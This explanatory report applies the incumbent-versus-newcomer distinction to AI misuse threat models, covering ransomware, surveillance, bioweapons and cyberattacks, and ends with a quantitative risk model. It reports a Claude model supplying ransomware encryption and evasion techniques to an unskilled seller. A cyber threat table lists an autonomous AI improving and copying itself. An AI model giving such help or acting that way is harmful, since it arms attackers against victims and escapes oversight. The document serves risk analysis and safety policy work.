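# Does AI strengthen actors who are already capable or enable new ones? Using the distinction in AI threat models

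## What the distinction means and where it came from

AI can make people more dangerous to one another by strengthening those who already have a harmful capability or hold power over others, or by giving a harmful capability to people who never had it. Analysts use this distinction in threat models, which are structured accounts of who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what means. The distinction covers deliberate use by people, not the separate worry that an AI system might pursue harmful ends of its own.

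The American company Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has investigated a case of each kind. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in the United Kingdom who had offered ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for unlocking them. Writing a version that evades security products takes knowledge of cryptography and of how Windows works internally, and the seller seemed to have neither. Claude supplied the encryption and evasion techniques, and the seller charged between $400 and $1,200 for the resulting packages. The case is good evidence that an unskilled person can produce capable ransomware, though the judgment about the seller's skill is Anthropic's own. It is weak evidence of how much damage followed, because the company gave no figures for sales or victims.

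The other case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A single consultant, probably working from Bamako, used Claude in place of an engineering team to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice traffic, flags people who use encryption, infers secret meetings and writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. The consultant designed it to get around Malian rules that require a court order for some of these records. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the deployment because the finished platform runs on AI models installed on local machines.

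A remedy for either case can make the other worse. Lawmakers could respond to the ransomware seller by requiring AI companies to identify every user, record what each one asks and open the records to the police. That would make it harder for unskilled criminals to get help, but it would also give a service like Mali's another database to search. Strong encryption, anonymous accounts and AI models that people can run on their own computers, beyond any company's control, could help protect Malian journalists. But the ransomware seller wants the same things, and already traded through a hidden website and an encrypted email provider.

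### Incumbents, newcomers and uplift

Writers on the subject have no settled names for the two groups. In this report, an *incumbent* is an actor who could already do the harmful thing without AI, or who already holds the power in question. A *newcomer* is an actor who could not do it without AI, or would almost certainly fail. *Enhancement* means that AI makes an incumbent's action more likely to succeed, larger, cheaper, faster or harder to resist. *Enablement* means that AI makes an actor able to do something that was practically impossible for them before.

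By Anthropic's account, the ransomware seller is a newcomer. Mali's intelligence service is an incumbent because it belongs to a state whose security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists, according to the US State Department and Human Rights Watch. Claude provided the service with engineering labor. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the news site Axios something similar about government users in general. He sees AI making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target (Sabin, 2026, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*).

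*Uplift* is the difference that AI makes to an actor's performance. Anthropic gauges it by how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. Measuring uplift requires a *baseline*, which is what the same actor could do with the other tools available, without the AI system being assessed. A striking result can be nearly worthless without one. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, cited an exercise in which students with no scientific background spent an hour with chatbots and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and leads on how to obtain them. No second group spent the same hour with only a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show whether the chatbots had made any difference.

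Baselines can also be higher than outsiders expect. *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer by Batalis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the AI tools of autumn 2023. It lists what beginners in biology can already learn from school courses, free videos and iGEM, a student genetic engineering competition with more than 75,000 past participants. Information was plentiful without AI. Succeeding in hands-on laboratory work was harder, and a chatbot that only explains concepts does little to help with that.

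Which of these labels fits an actor depends on the task. Seiichi Endo, the lead scientist of the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, had a doctorate in virology. According to Sandbrink, one explanation among others for the failure of the cult's biological weapons program is that Endo did not appreciate the difference between the botulinum bacterium and the toxin it produces. Endo was an expert on viruses but close to a beginner on bacterial toxins. An AI adviser could have helped such a person a good deal, although sorting people by academic degree would put Endo among those who need no help.

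A single operation can also include both newcomers and incumbents. For years North Korea has placed IT workers in foreign technology companies under false pretenses to earn money for its weapons programs. It used to train them for years at its best universities, which probably limited how many it could send. Anthropic found operators who held engineering jobs with Claude's help even though they could not write basic code or a professional email in English. These operators are newcomers to software engineering, but they work for a regime that is an incumbent at sanctions evasion, and AI strengthened the regime by enabling them. Saying only that "AI enables unskilled actors" describes the workers correctly but leaves out the regime that profits from their work.

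### Cheap weapons and dear ones

The idea is much older than AI. About ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell published *You and the Atom Bomb* in the British weekly *Tribune* (19 October 1945). He complained that newspapers had neglected the most urgent question about the new weapon, which was how hard it was to make. There had been rumors that once physicists split the atom, any madman with a laboratory might blow up civilization. President Truman's remarks suggested instead that the bomb was enormously expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to build it.

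Orwell fitted this into a general rule, to which he expected exceptions. An age tends toward despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as despotic weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. A complex weapon "makes the strong stronger", he wrote, while a simple one "gives claws to the weak", as long as nobody can counter it. He argued that the musket made the American and French revolutions possible, and that smuggled rifles let Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans fight for their independence. He thought the atomic bomb would favour the strong. The most likely outcome, in his view, was two or three super-states that would tacitly agree never to use it on one another and would go on ruling everyone else.

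Orwell drew the same distinction between enhancement and enablement, but he mostly saw it as a gain when the weak acquired weapons. Writers on AI misuse mostly see it as a threat, because they more often have a pathogen in mind than a musket. Orwell did acknowledge that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world back into barbarism, though he thought it might also have ended the centralized police state.

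Cost is also a less reliable guide to AI than it was to battleships. As Sandbrink noted, a few companies build the large general models through long, expensive training runs, and groups with far less money can then adapt those models for their own purposes. Analysts therefore can't apply Orwell's rule to AI as a whole and have to consider each use separately.

### From expanding threats to barriers and ceilings

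*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) brought the question to AI. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford and had 26 authors from universities, companies and advocacy groups. It predicted that AI would expand existing threats because AI systems are often *efficient* and *scalable*. An efficient system, once trained, does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, so more actors can afford an attack. A scalable system can do the task many more times with extra computing power or extra copies, so actors who could already attack can attack far more often. Together, these changes make it worthwhile to attack victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

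Their main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message tailored to one victim. Doing it well takes skilled research into the victim's friends and colleagues. If software does the research and writing, even an attacker who doesn't speak the victim's language can do it, which is enablement. Brundage and colleagues put enhancement under the same heading, since an experienced gang can also use the software to send tailored messages in bulk, where it once had to choose between a few good messages and many crude ones.

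They distinguish these expanded threats from new ones, such as a synthetic copy of a real person's voice or a swarm of drones too numerous for human pilots to steer. Both incumbents and newcomers can pose either kind of threat. The expansion of existing threats includes both groups, and a petty swindler can use a cloned voice as well as a secret service can.

Brundage and colleagues used the word "incumbents" for governments in power, and observed that social media had helped both them and the people protesting against them. They expected AI to help entrenched authoritarian regimes more. Such regimes could already gather data on most of their citizens, but many could not afford to use it, and AI would cut the cost by picking out the people and video clips worth an official's attention. This was a forecast in 2018, when Brundage and colleagues also knew of no publicly documented cyberattack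 that used AI. The surveillance forecast has held up well. Besides Lakana 360, Anthropic described a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, where an AI assistant produced thousands of investigations a month.

Sandbrink sharpened the distinction for biology by tying each route to a type of tool. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would mainly lower barriers. They can combine scattered sources, explain them to a non-expert and point out things the user did not know to ask about. Sandbrink expected them to help more with unwritten adjustments to a procedure, which an experienced colleague could put into words, than with physical laboratory skills, such as handling a pipette. Biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents, would mainly raise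 the ceiling of harm. Skilled users might use them to design pathogens worse than any in nature.

Design tools could also change what governments want. The United States never included its 1960s biological weapons in its war plans, because they spoiled quickly and might have harmed its own troops. More predictable agents would remove some of that reluctance. AI could therefore raise the risk from a state without giving it any knowledge it couldn't already get.

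Sandbrink set out four cases in a grid. With neither tool, only a few actors can cause large-scale biological harm. Language models alone make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools alone extend what the most capable actors can do. Together, the tools make those extended capabilities available to more people, so Sandbrink did not treat the division of labor between them as permanent. That division is now outdated, because general models have come to help trained people too. According to Anthropic, a group with links to Russian state espionage used ordinary Claude models to automate much of its work and to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

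### The same split under other names

OpenAI named both routes when it assessed ChatGPT Agent, a general-purpose system that can browse the web and run code. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran's commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, lists them as "Novice Uplift" and "Expert Enhancement". OpenAI had no definitive proof that the system would help a beginner make a weapon, but it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. The two labels therefore describe the company's concerns rather than measurements of either effect.

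Other writers divide the field in nearly the same place, though seldom in exactly the same place.

| Source | Newcomers | Incumbents | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orwell | A simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" | A complex weapon "makes the strong stronger" | Turns on the cost of the weapon, not the skill of its user |
| Brundage and colleagues | More actors able to attack | Able actors attacking at a higher rate | New kinds of attack may favor either group |
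| Sandbrink | Lower barriers | A higher ceiling of harm | The higher ceiling may come within newcomers' reach |
| Batalis | "Scientifically naive" users | "Scientifically knowledgeable" users | A knowledgeable user may still lack one vital specialty |
| Teran | "Novice Uplift" | "Expert Enhancement" | The expert category covers known biological threats only |

The pairs of terms from biology all sort people by training, which makes sense for laboratory work. They don't cover Mali's intelligence service, whose advantage over the people it watches is power, not scientific knowledge. In surveillance, a government official with no technical skill can be an incumbent, and the broader pair of terms is meant to cover such cases.

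### Why remedies can conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI, has stated the practical difficulty most directly. Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, surveyed ways in which human decisions about very powerful AI could end in catastrophe, and concluded that many of the risks, such as terrorism and the creeping growth of surveillance, call for "seemingly contradictory approaches". In one scenario, governments adopt surveillance that is necessary to stop rogue actors with dangerous AI, then extend it to other purposes, and end in totalitarian rule. Martin acknowledged scoring the scenarios by intuition, so the scores are a poor guide to likelihood. The claim that the remedies conflict needs less support, because it follows from what the remedies do.

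Brundage and colleagues had already described a political path to the same result. They warned that digital and physical attacks might let institutions justify moving toward more authoritarian policies. On that view, harm by newcomers can strengthen incumbents even if no safeguard is badly designed, because frightened publics accept measures they would otherwise refuse. Sandbrink encountered the problem again when considering who should have access to a powerful model. Giving only chosen actors access could entrench social inequality, while giving everyone access could let non-experts obtain instructions for a pandemic virus.

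The word "seemingly" in Martin's phrase matters because some safeguards avoid the conflict. Sandbrink's preferred measure was to legally require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. This obstructs both amateurs and trained biologists when they try to turn a digital design into physical material, and it does not require monitoring the general population. But much screening compares orders with the genetic sequences of known dangerous agents, and Sandbrink expected design tools to help skilled users produce harmful agents that resemble none of them. Unless screening improves along with the tools, it will eventually fail to stop experts, though it will still stop beginners.

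## How to sort a threat by actor, baseline and bottleneck

A remedy aimed at one group can strengthen the other, so an analyst needs to know which group a threat involves before recommending anything. The sorting takes five steps, in this order:

1. Name the actor and what the actor is trying to do.
2. State what that actor could do without the AI system.
3. Find the bottleneck, which is the missing input that stops the actor or limits the damage.
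4. Say which input AI supplies: knowledge, labor, new designs, or a substitute for other people's cooperation.
5. Label the threat as enhancement of an incumbent, enablement of a newcomer, or both.

Labels like "novice" and "expert" are a poor starting point because writers use them for different people. Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), collected the descriptions of malicious actors in AI developers' safety policies. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as its example of medium skill, so a chemistry graduate could be a novice in one policy and a medium-skilled actor in the other. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no actor. The AI company Magic was unusually specific for cyberattacks, describing a malicious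 actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power.

### Working through the steps

Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. All six describe the actor's means, so the analyst has to add the actor's goals and any office the actor holds.

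It helps to state the aim as a harm of a certain kind and size, not as a method. If the aim is "release a virus that no one has ever made", every government is a newcomer, and any improvement in weapons counts as enablement. But if the aim is "kill tens of thousands of people with a disease", a state that can already mass-produce smallpox is an incumbent, and a more dangerous virus would enhance what it can do.

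The baseline in step 2 is seldom a plain yes or no. CSET, the Georgetown center that published Batalis's explainer, found that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI, so the analyst has to ask how much harm they can cause and how reliably. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimated that about 20 percent of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could already make a virus in a laboratory, compared with about 1 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. These figures are one researcher's judgments rather than measurements, but if they are even roughly right, most biology PhDs are not incumbents for this task, although a few bachelor's graduates are.

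Bottlenecks differ by field. In cyberattacks, the bottleneck has historically been the specialist expertise needed to find software flaws and turn them into working attacks, according to *Offense at Scale* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Biology may have several bottlenecks at once. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single technical step blocks every attempt, and that an actor who clears one would still face the rest. An AI system that removes one obstacle may change little if the others are strong, while one that removes several can raise the risk by more than the sum of the separate effects.

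Examples help distinguish the four inputs in step 4. The ransomware seller Anthropic described got knowledge from AI, and Mali's intelligence service got engineering labor. Biological design tools could supply new designs. The fourth input, a substitute for willing people, matters most to people in power. A ruler who wants to read everyone's mail needs thousands of willing readers, and some of them may refuse, leak or do the job badly. Software that does the reading needs only a few willing people to run it. Sometimes AI offers an actor only what it already has, so there is no uplift to label.

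"Both" is a legitimate answer in step 5, but the analyst should write a separate entry for each half, naming its actor and aim. For example, North Korea's IT workers and the regime behind them need separate entries because a remedy for one may have little effect on the other. Training employers to spot impostors addresses the workers but does less about the regime, which has other ways to earn money.

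### Moulange's five types of actor

A widely used scale for biological threats sorts actors into five types. It comes from a 2024 paper by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Richard Moulange, who co-wrote the paper, described the types in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. *Novices* have little training in biology or AI and few resources. *Highly capable individuals* are often experts in one branch of biology or AI, with a doctorate or more. *Somewhat*, *moderately* and *highly capable groups* rank above them. Each step up brings more people, money and expertise, and more ability to evade the police or hack AI companies.

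Righetti uses nearly the same five types and puts numbers on them.

| Moulange's type | People and facilities, in Righetti's version | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | One to five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree, working at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly capable individuals | One to five people with relevant doctorates, perhaps with access to a university laboratory | $10,000 to $1 million |
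| Somewhat capable groups | Up to tens of people with relevant doctorates and a moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million |
| Moderately capable groups | More than tens of such people, purpose-built facilities, possibly state ties | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable groups | A world-class team with state-of-the-art facilities, probably with state ties | $100 million to $10 billion |

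Sources draw the lines between the types differently. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the lower four types, and its novices know less biology than an undergraduate, while Righetti's may hold a degree. The framework also reports experts' hypothesis that expert-level scientific knowledge and reasoning would considerably help every type on its list except novices. The experts expect help with troubleshooting laboratory work to matter most to novices, skilled individuals and somewhat capable groups, and less to moderately capable groups. If they are right, the analyst can't answer step 4 by looking at the AI system alone, because a beginner and a research team would benefit differently from the same chatbot.

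The two-way split is too coarse for *mid-tier actors*, who have real but incomplete skill, like a trained biologist who lacks one specialty. They might well fail without AI, but their failure would not be almost certain, so neither label fits well. Moulange thinks AI helps this group most. Estimating their chance of success with and without AI is more useful than applying either label.

### Irregular's matrix for cyberattacks

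Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024) uses a table to combine the type of actor with the type of help, which a ranking of actors by skill leaves out. One column covers upgrades in expertise, which let an actor do harder things, and another covers upgrades in scale, which let an actor do more. A third covers tools made by third parties.

| Actor | Expertise upgrade | Scale upgrade | Third-party tools |
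|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Doing harm once they have access to a system | Learning that a cyberattack is an option | Access to today's most advanced capabilities |
| Technical non-expert | Running an attack from start to finish | Learning that a cyberattack is an option | Automated attack tool |
| Niche expert, such as a crime group | Attacking well-defended targets | Tailored phishing and other crime in bulk | Automated attack tool |
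| Cybersecurity expert | Running a long, stealthy campaign of the kind associated with states | Finding and ranking targets | Automated attack tool |
| Nation-state | Entirely new kinds of attack | Far more state campaigns at once | Automated attack tool |
| AI model acting by itself | Improving itself | Copying itself | None listed |

For the two least skilled groups, an upgrade in expertise is mostly enablement. An upgrade in scale gives them little more than the idea of attacking, because they can't yet carry out even one attack. For crime groups and states, an upgrade in scale is the clearest case of enhancement. A crime group that gains the expertise to break into well-defended targets is harder to classify. It already commits fraud but may be new to robbing a major bank, so the answer again depends on the aim written down in step 1. Irregular lists these combinations as threats to consider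 and doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

Neither scale covers someone whose advantage is power over other people, so the last two rows of the next table use only the five steps.

### Six actors sorted

The final two actors are hypothetical. Aum Shinrikyo takes two rows because its position differed between chemistry and biology.

| Actor and aim | Without AI | Bottleneck | What AI could supply | Label |
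|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner selling ransomware | Unable to write it | Knowledge of encryption and Windows | Knowledge, and the labor of writing code | Newcomer |
| Lone specialist, as in the official account of the 2001 anthrax letters | Able to make a small attack | None evident for an attack of that size | Little | Incumbent, if the official account is right |
| Aum Shinrikyo, killing with nerve gas | Able | Limits on scale, not basic ability | Labor and planning | Incumbent |
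| Aum Shinrikyo, mass killing with bacteria | Failed repeatedly | Hands-on skill, among other things | Knowledge, but not practiced hands | Newcomer |
| State program like the Soviet one, causing an epidemic | Able | Agents worse than known ones | New designs | Incumbent |
| Head of government, ruling beyond legal limits | Holds office but faces refusals | Cooperation of officials, police and soldiers | A substitute for that cooperation | Incumbent |
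| Executive at an AI company, seizing political power | Controls advanced models but no public authority | Authority, and the cooperation of staff and officials | Labor and a substitute for cooperation | Both |

The anthrax row depends on who sent the letters. They went to three media offices and two US senators and led to 22 cases of anthrax and five deaths, as CIDRAP News reported in *NRC* (2011). The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist who died by suicide in July 2008 while the bureau was preparing charges. Moulange offers Ivins as the model of a highly capable individual but cautions that nobody has proved the case with total confidence. A review committee concluded in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it made no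 finding on anyone's guilt. According to Arab News, the committee also "could reach no significant conclusions regarding the skill set of the perpetrator". If Ivins did it, the attacker was a specialist with privileged access who had little need of an AI adviser. Otherwise, the baseline is unknown and the case shouldn't serve as evidence about lone specialists.

At its peak, the Soviet biological weapons program employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Biopreparat, nominally a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, was the better-known part, but the Defense Ministry ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Moulange notes that the program could already produce pandemic viruses in the 1980s, so a chatbot that explained known agents would have added little.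 Help with designing new ones would have mattered more. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) describes how the Soviet government set out to build the program on newly discovered biotechnology at about the time President Nixon ended the American one. This is a clear precedent for an incumbent reorganizing around a new technology.

The head of government already has the legal authority to give orders, but those orders work only if other people carry them out. AI that replaces some of those people removes their chance to refuse. The AI company executive already controls powerful models and the people who build them, but is a newcomer to government, without an army, a police force or an electoral mandate.

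### Where the sorting gets difficult

#### Strong in one field, new to another

Aum Shinrikyo was large and well funded, but its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Righetti puts its spending on weapons of mass destruction at about $60 million, between the estimates for the biological programs of South Africa ($30 million) and Iraq ($80 million). Its nerve gas attacks in 1994 and 1995, by contrast, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

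Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributed the difference partly to the kind of skill involved. A suitably trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" that Endo, the cult's virologist, did not have. Aum therefore needs to be sorted separately for chemical and biological weapons, because its money or membership alone would place it among capable groups for both.

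Even then, the cult lacked more than knowledge. Bleek thinks that if it had solved one problem in its biological work, others would probably have stopped it. Danzig's team found that senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's leader. An AI adviser might have caught some scientific mistakes, but it is much less clear that it would have made the members honest with their leader.

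An analyst who records only an actor's skill will miss insiders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that they can do serious damage with little technical skill because they already have access. A disgruntled clerk may therefore be an incumbent in access but a newcomer in skill, and AI that supplies the skill gives the clerk both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can get around checks on identity and authorization, which makes safeguards built into a model less effective.

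#### A state without a program

Some states have the scientists, laboratories and money for a biological weapons program but have not decided to start one. As Moulange recalls, the US State Department has assessed China's biological capabilities as impressive but has not officially judged that it has an active program. A state with the capability but no program still counts as an incumbent, although it poses no present biological weapons threat.

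CNAS (2024) attributes much of states' restraint with biological weapons to how unwieldy and imprecise these weapons are. Better design tools could weaken that restraint. The five steps treat the aim as fixed, so the analyst would have to run them twice, once with the government's present aim and once with the aim it might adopt if the weapon improved.

Not every state belongs at the top of the scale. Moulange describes North Korea as a mid-tier state that, on the public evidence, cannot do everything the most sophisticated programs could. For some of the harms it might seek to cause, it is closer to a newcomer than you would expect of a state.

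#### One model that serves both groups

Analysts could sort tools instead of users as long as Sandbrink's division between chatbots and design tools held. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that this division has begun to blur, and that Moulange expects people to put their biological questions to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. If one agent can explain a basic technique to a student and operate a design tool for a specialist, it fits both categories, so the analyst has to run the steps once for each actor who can plausibly get access.

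Irregular's third column covers cases where someone makes an automated attack tool and other people use it. The maker may be an expert whom AI has only sped up, while the buyers could not have attacked anyone without the tool, so each actor needs a separate baseline.

#### Agents that do the whole task

The steps so far assume that the user's own skill matters, but it matters less as agents take over more of the work. In a summary of the Moulange interview, Wiblin (2026) says that the range of people who can attempt dangerous biological work expands dramatically as agents complete more steps without human help. In the extreme case, an agent plans and carries out a cyberattack from a single instruction. A beginner and an expert then get the same result, so sorting them by training is pointless.

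Even when an AI agent supplies the expertise, an actor still needs access to a capable agent, money to run it, and enough secrecy to avoid arrest. A crime group can run a thousand copies where a teenager can afford one, so incumbents can still operate at a larger scale than newcomers. Biology also requires physical work, so differences in facilities and hands-on skill remain as long as the agent can't do that work.

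Standard records of attacks may not show this change. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' techniques. Every observation fitted a category, but the catalog had no entry for the behavior that set the most dangerous actors apart, such as letting AI direct an attack and change course with no human involved. Analysts working from such records should therefore note who or what carried out each step, along with the technique.

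## How to estimate which group adds more risk

Sorting a threat tells the analyst who is involved, but not how much danger AI adds through each of them. AI might raise a beginner's chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and make a state's weapon slightly deadlier. Which matters more depends on how many such beginners would try and how much damage each attempt would do. A simple formula puts these quantities together:

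Added risk = the sum, over all groups, of N × (P₁ × H₁ − P₀ × H₀)

N is the number of actors in a group who would attempt the harm in a given period, such as a year. P₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with AI, and H₁ is the average harm a success then causes. P₀ and H₀ are the same quantities at the baseline. The expression in parentheses is the harm that AI adds to each attempt.

In the formula, enablement raises an actor's chance of success from almost zero. Enhancement can raise that chance too, but if the actor would have succeeded anyway, it must add risk mostly through greater harm or more frequent attacks. Where one actor can attack many times, as in cybercrime, N should count attempts instead of actors. If AI leads more people to try, N also differs with and without AI, and the added risk from each group is N₁ × P₁ × H₁ − N₀ × P₀ × H₀.

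H needs a separate value for each group. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) states that a small fraction of cyberattacks does a disproportionate share of the harm, and that the risk is often concentrated among a few highly capable attackers. An analyst who gives every attacker the same average H will overstate the share of risk that comes from beginners.

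### The success curve

In the interview with Moulange, Wiblin pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, where people fail however much coaching they get, and at the top, where people succeed without help. It is steep in between, so a given amount of help raises the chance of success most for people in the middle. This was Wiblin's intuition after about a minute's thought and was not based on measurements. Moulange reached a similar view of who gains most by looking at studies of AI assistance.

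The position of the curve depends on how hard the task is. Wiblin's example of a very hard task is making mirror bacteria, which are built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules and which human immune systems could not recognize. Nobody has made them, and probably only a state program would be close enough to success for AI to make a real difference. A basic chemical attack is at the other extreme. A dedicated group of semi-experts might manage one without AI, so AI could help novices the most.

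### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. A common formula for an S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the actor's skill minus the task's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. An actor whose skill equals the difficulty has x = 0 and succeeds half the time. Suppose x is −6 for a novice, −1 for a mid-tier actor and +3 for an expert, and AI adds 2 to each.

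| Actor | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in percentage points | Success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| Mid-tier actor | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46 | 2.7 |
| Expert | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4 | 1.04 |

If every success causes one unit of harm, AI adds about 0.016 units per novice attempt, 0.46 per mid-tier attempt and 0.04 per expert attempt. One mid-tier attempt adds about as much as 30 novice attempts, so novices add more risk in total only if they outnumber mid-tier actors by more than about 30 to 1. The ratio is between people who would attempt the harm, not between all novices and mid-tier actors in the population.

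AI multiplies the novice's chance of success by seven and the mid-tier actor's by less than three, but the mid-tier actor accounts for far more of the added harm (last column). An estimate that reports only the multiplier can make novices look like the main problem even though their attempts still nearly always fail.

If AI also lets the expert build a weapon that does twice the harm, the expert's gain per attempt becomes (0.993 × 2) − (0.953 × 1), or about 1.03 units instead of 0.04. That is more than twice the mid-tier actor's gain. A study that measured only the expert's success rate would miss nearly all of this gain.

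Which actor gains the most depends on the difficulty, as Wiblin suggested. The next table again uses one unit of harm per success.

| Task | Novice's gain | Mid-tier actor's gain | Expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points easier | 46 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| Original difficulty | 1.6 | 46 | 4 |
| 4 points harder | 0.03 | 4 | 46 |

The strength of the AI system also matters. If it adds 6 instead of 2 at the original difficulty, the novice gains about 50 percentage points, the mid-tier actor 72 and the expert 5. Novices then need to outnumber mid-tier actors by only about 1.5 to 1 to add more risk. The mid-tier actors' large advantage in the first table depends on AI giving only modest help, and it shrinks as AI agents take over more of the work.

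### Counting the people who would try

A simple base-rate argument favors worrying about novices. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if given the opportunity. That rate implies 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 Americans with doctorates in biology. With 1,500 malicious novices for every malicious expert, the novices could pose the greater danger even if each is far less likely to succeed.

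The worked example supports the argument only if the novices' starting level is not too low. If the biologists get the mid-tier gain, AI adds about 0.09 units of harm through them and 4.7 through the novices, roughly 50 times as much. But if the novices start at −10 instead of −6, their total also falls to about 0.09, and the two groups add about the same harm. An unaided novice succeeds about once in 400 attempts at −6 and about once in 22,000 at −10. A trial with a hundred participants would probably produce no successes at either level, so the argument depends on a starting level that is very hard to measure.

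Experts may, however, be more likely than other people to have malicious intentions. Endo of Aum Shinrikyo was a malicious expert, and Ivins may have been another, but two cases can't establish how common such experts are. An expert's attempt would probably also do more damage. Experts also benefit from a new AI system before novices do, but this affects the timing of the risk more than its size.

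Righetti gives two reasons to expect more intent among experts. A trained biologist is more likely to think of a biological attack, and people are more willing to spend months on a project that they have a fair chance of finishing. Righetti estimates that 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year, and that the rate is ten times lower among people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). A tenfold difference weakens the base-rate argument but doesn't defeat it. In the worked example, there would be 2 malicious biologists instead of 0.2, and the 300 novices would still add about five times as much risk.

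### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti's report for GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, applies this kind of calculation to one threat. An individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, makes and releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with a given education and enough money
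2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could also get the materials, avoid arrest and release the virus
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

Righetti then supposes that an AI system passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it enables an extra 10 percent of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus. It also helps STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges finds satisfactory. The table shows the central estimates for three groups. The last two columns give the results of multiplying those estimates, assuming a 20 percent chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

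| Group | People worldwide | Laboratory success, without and with AI | Would try, per million per year, without and with AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic, without and with AI | Share of the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.12%, 0.23% | 12% |
| STEM bachelor's degree | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.03%, 0.69% | 68% |
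| Everyone else with enough money | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.01%, 0.21% | 20% |

Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI but only about an eighth of the risk that AI adds. The gain is 10 percentage points for STEM graduates and 20 for the biologists, but there are more than 100 times as many STEM graduates. The biologists' share of the risk without AI is relevant to preventing attacks today, and their share of the added risk is relevant to deciding whether to release an AI system.

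Righetti ran simulations using many random combinations of plausible values and estimated the total yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent without AI and about 1 percent with it. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, averaged over many possible years, most of which would have no attack. The 90 percent range for the 14,000 figure is about 1,200 to 305,000.

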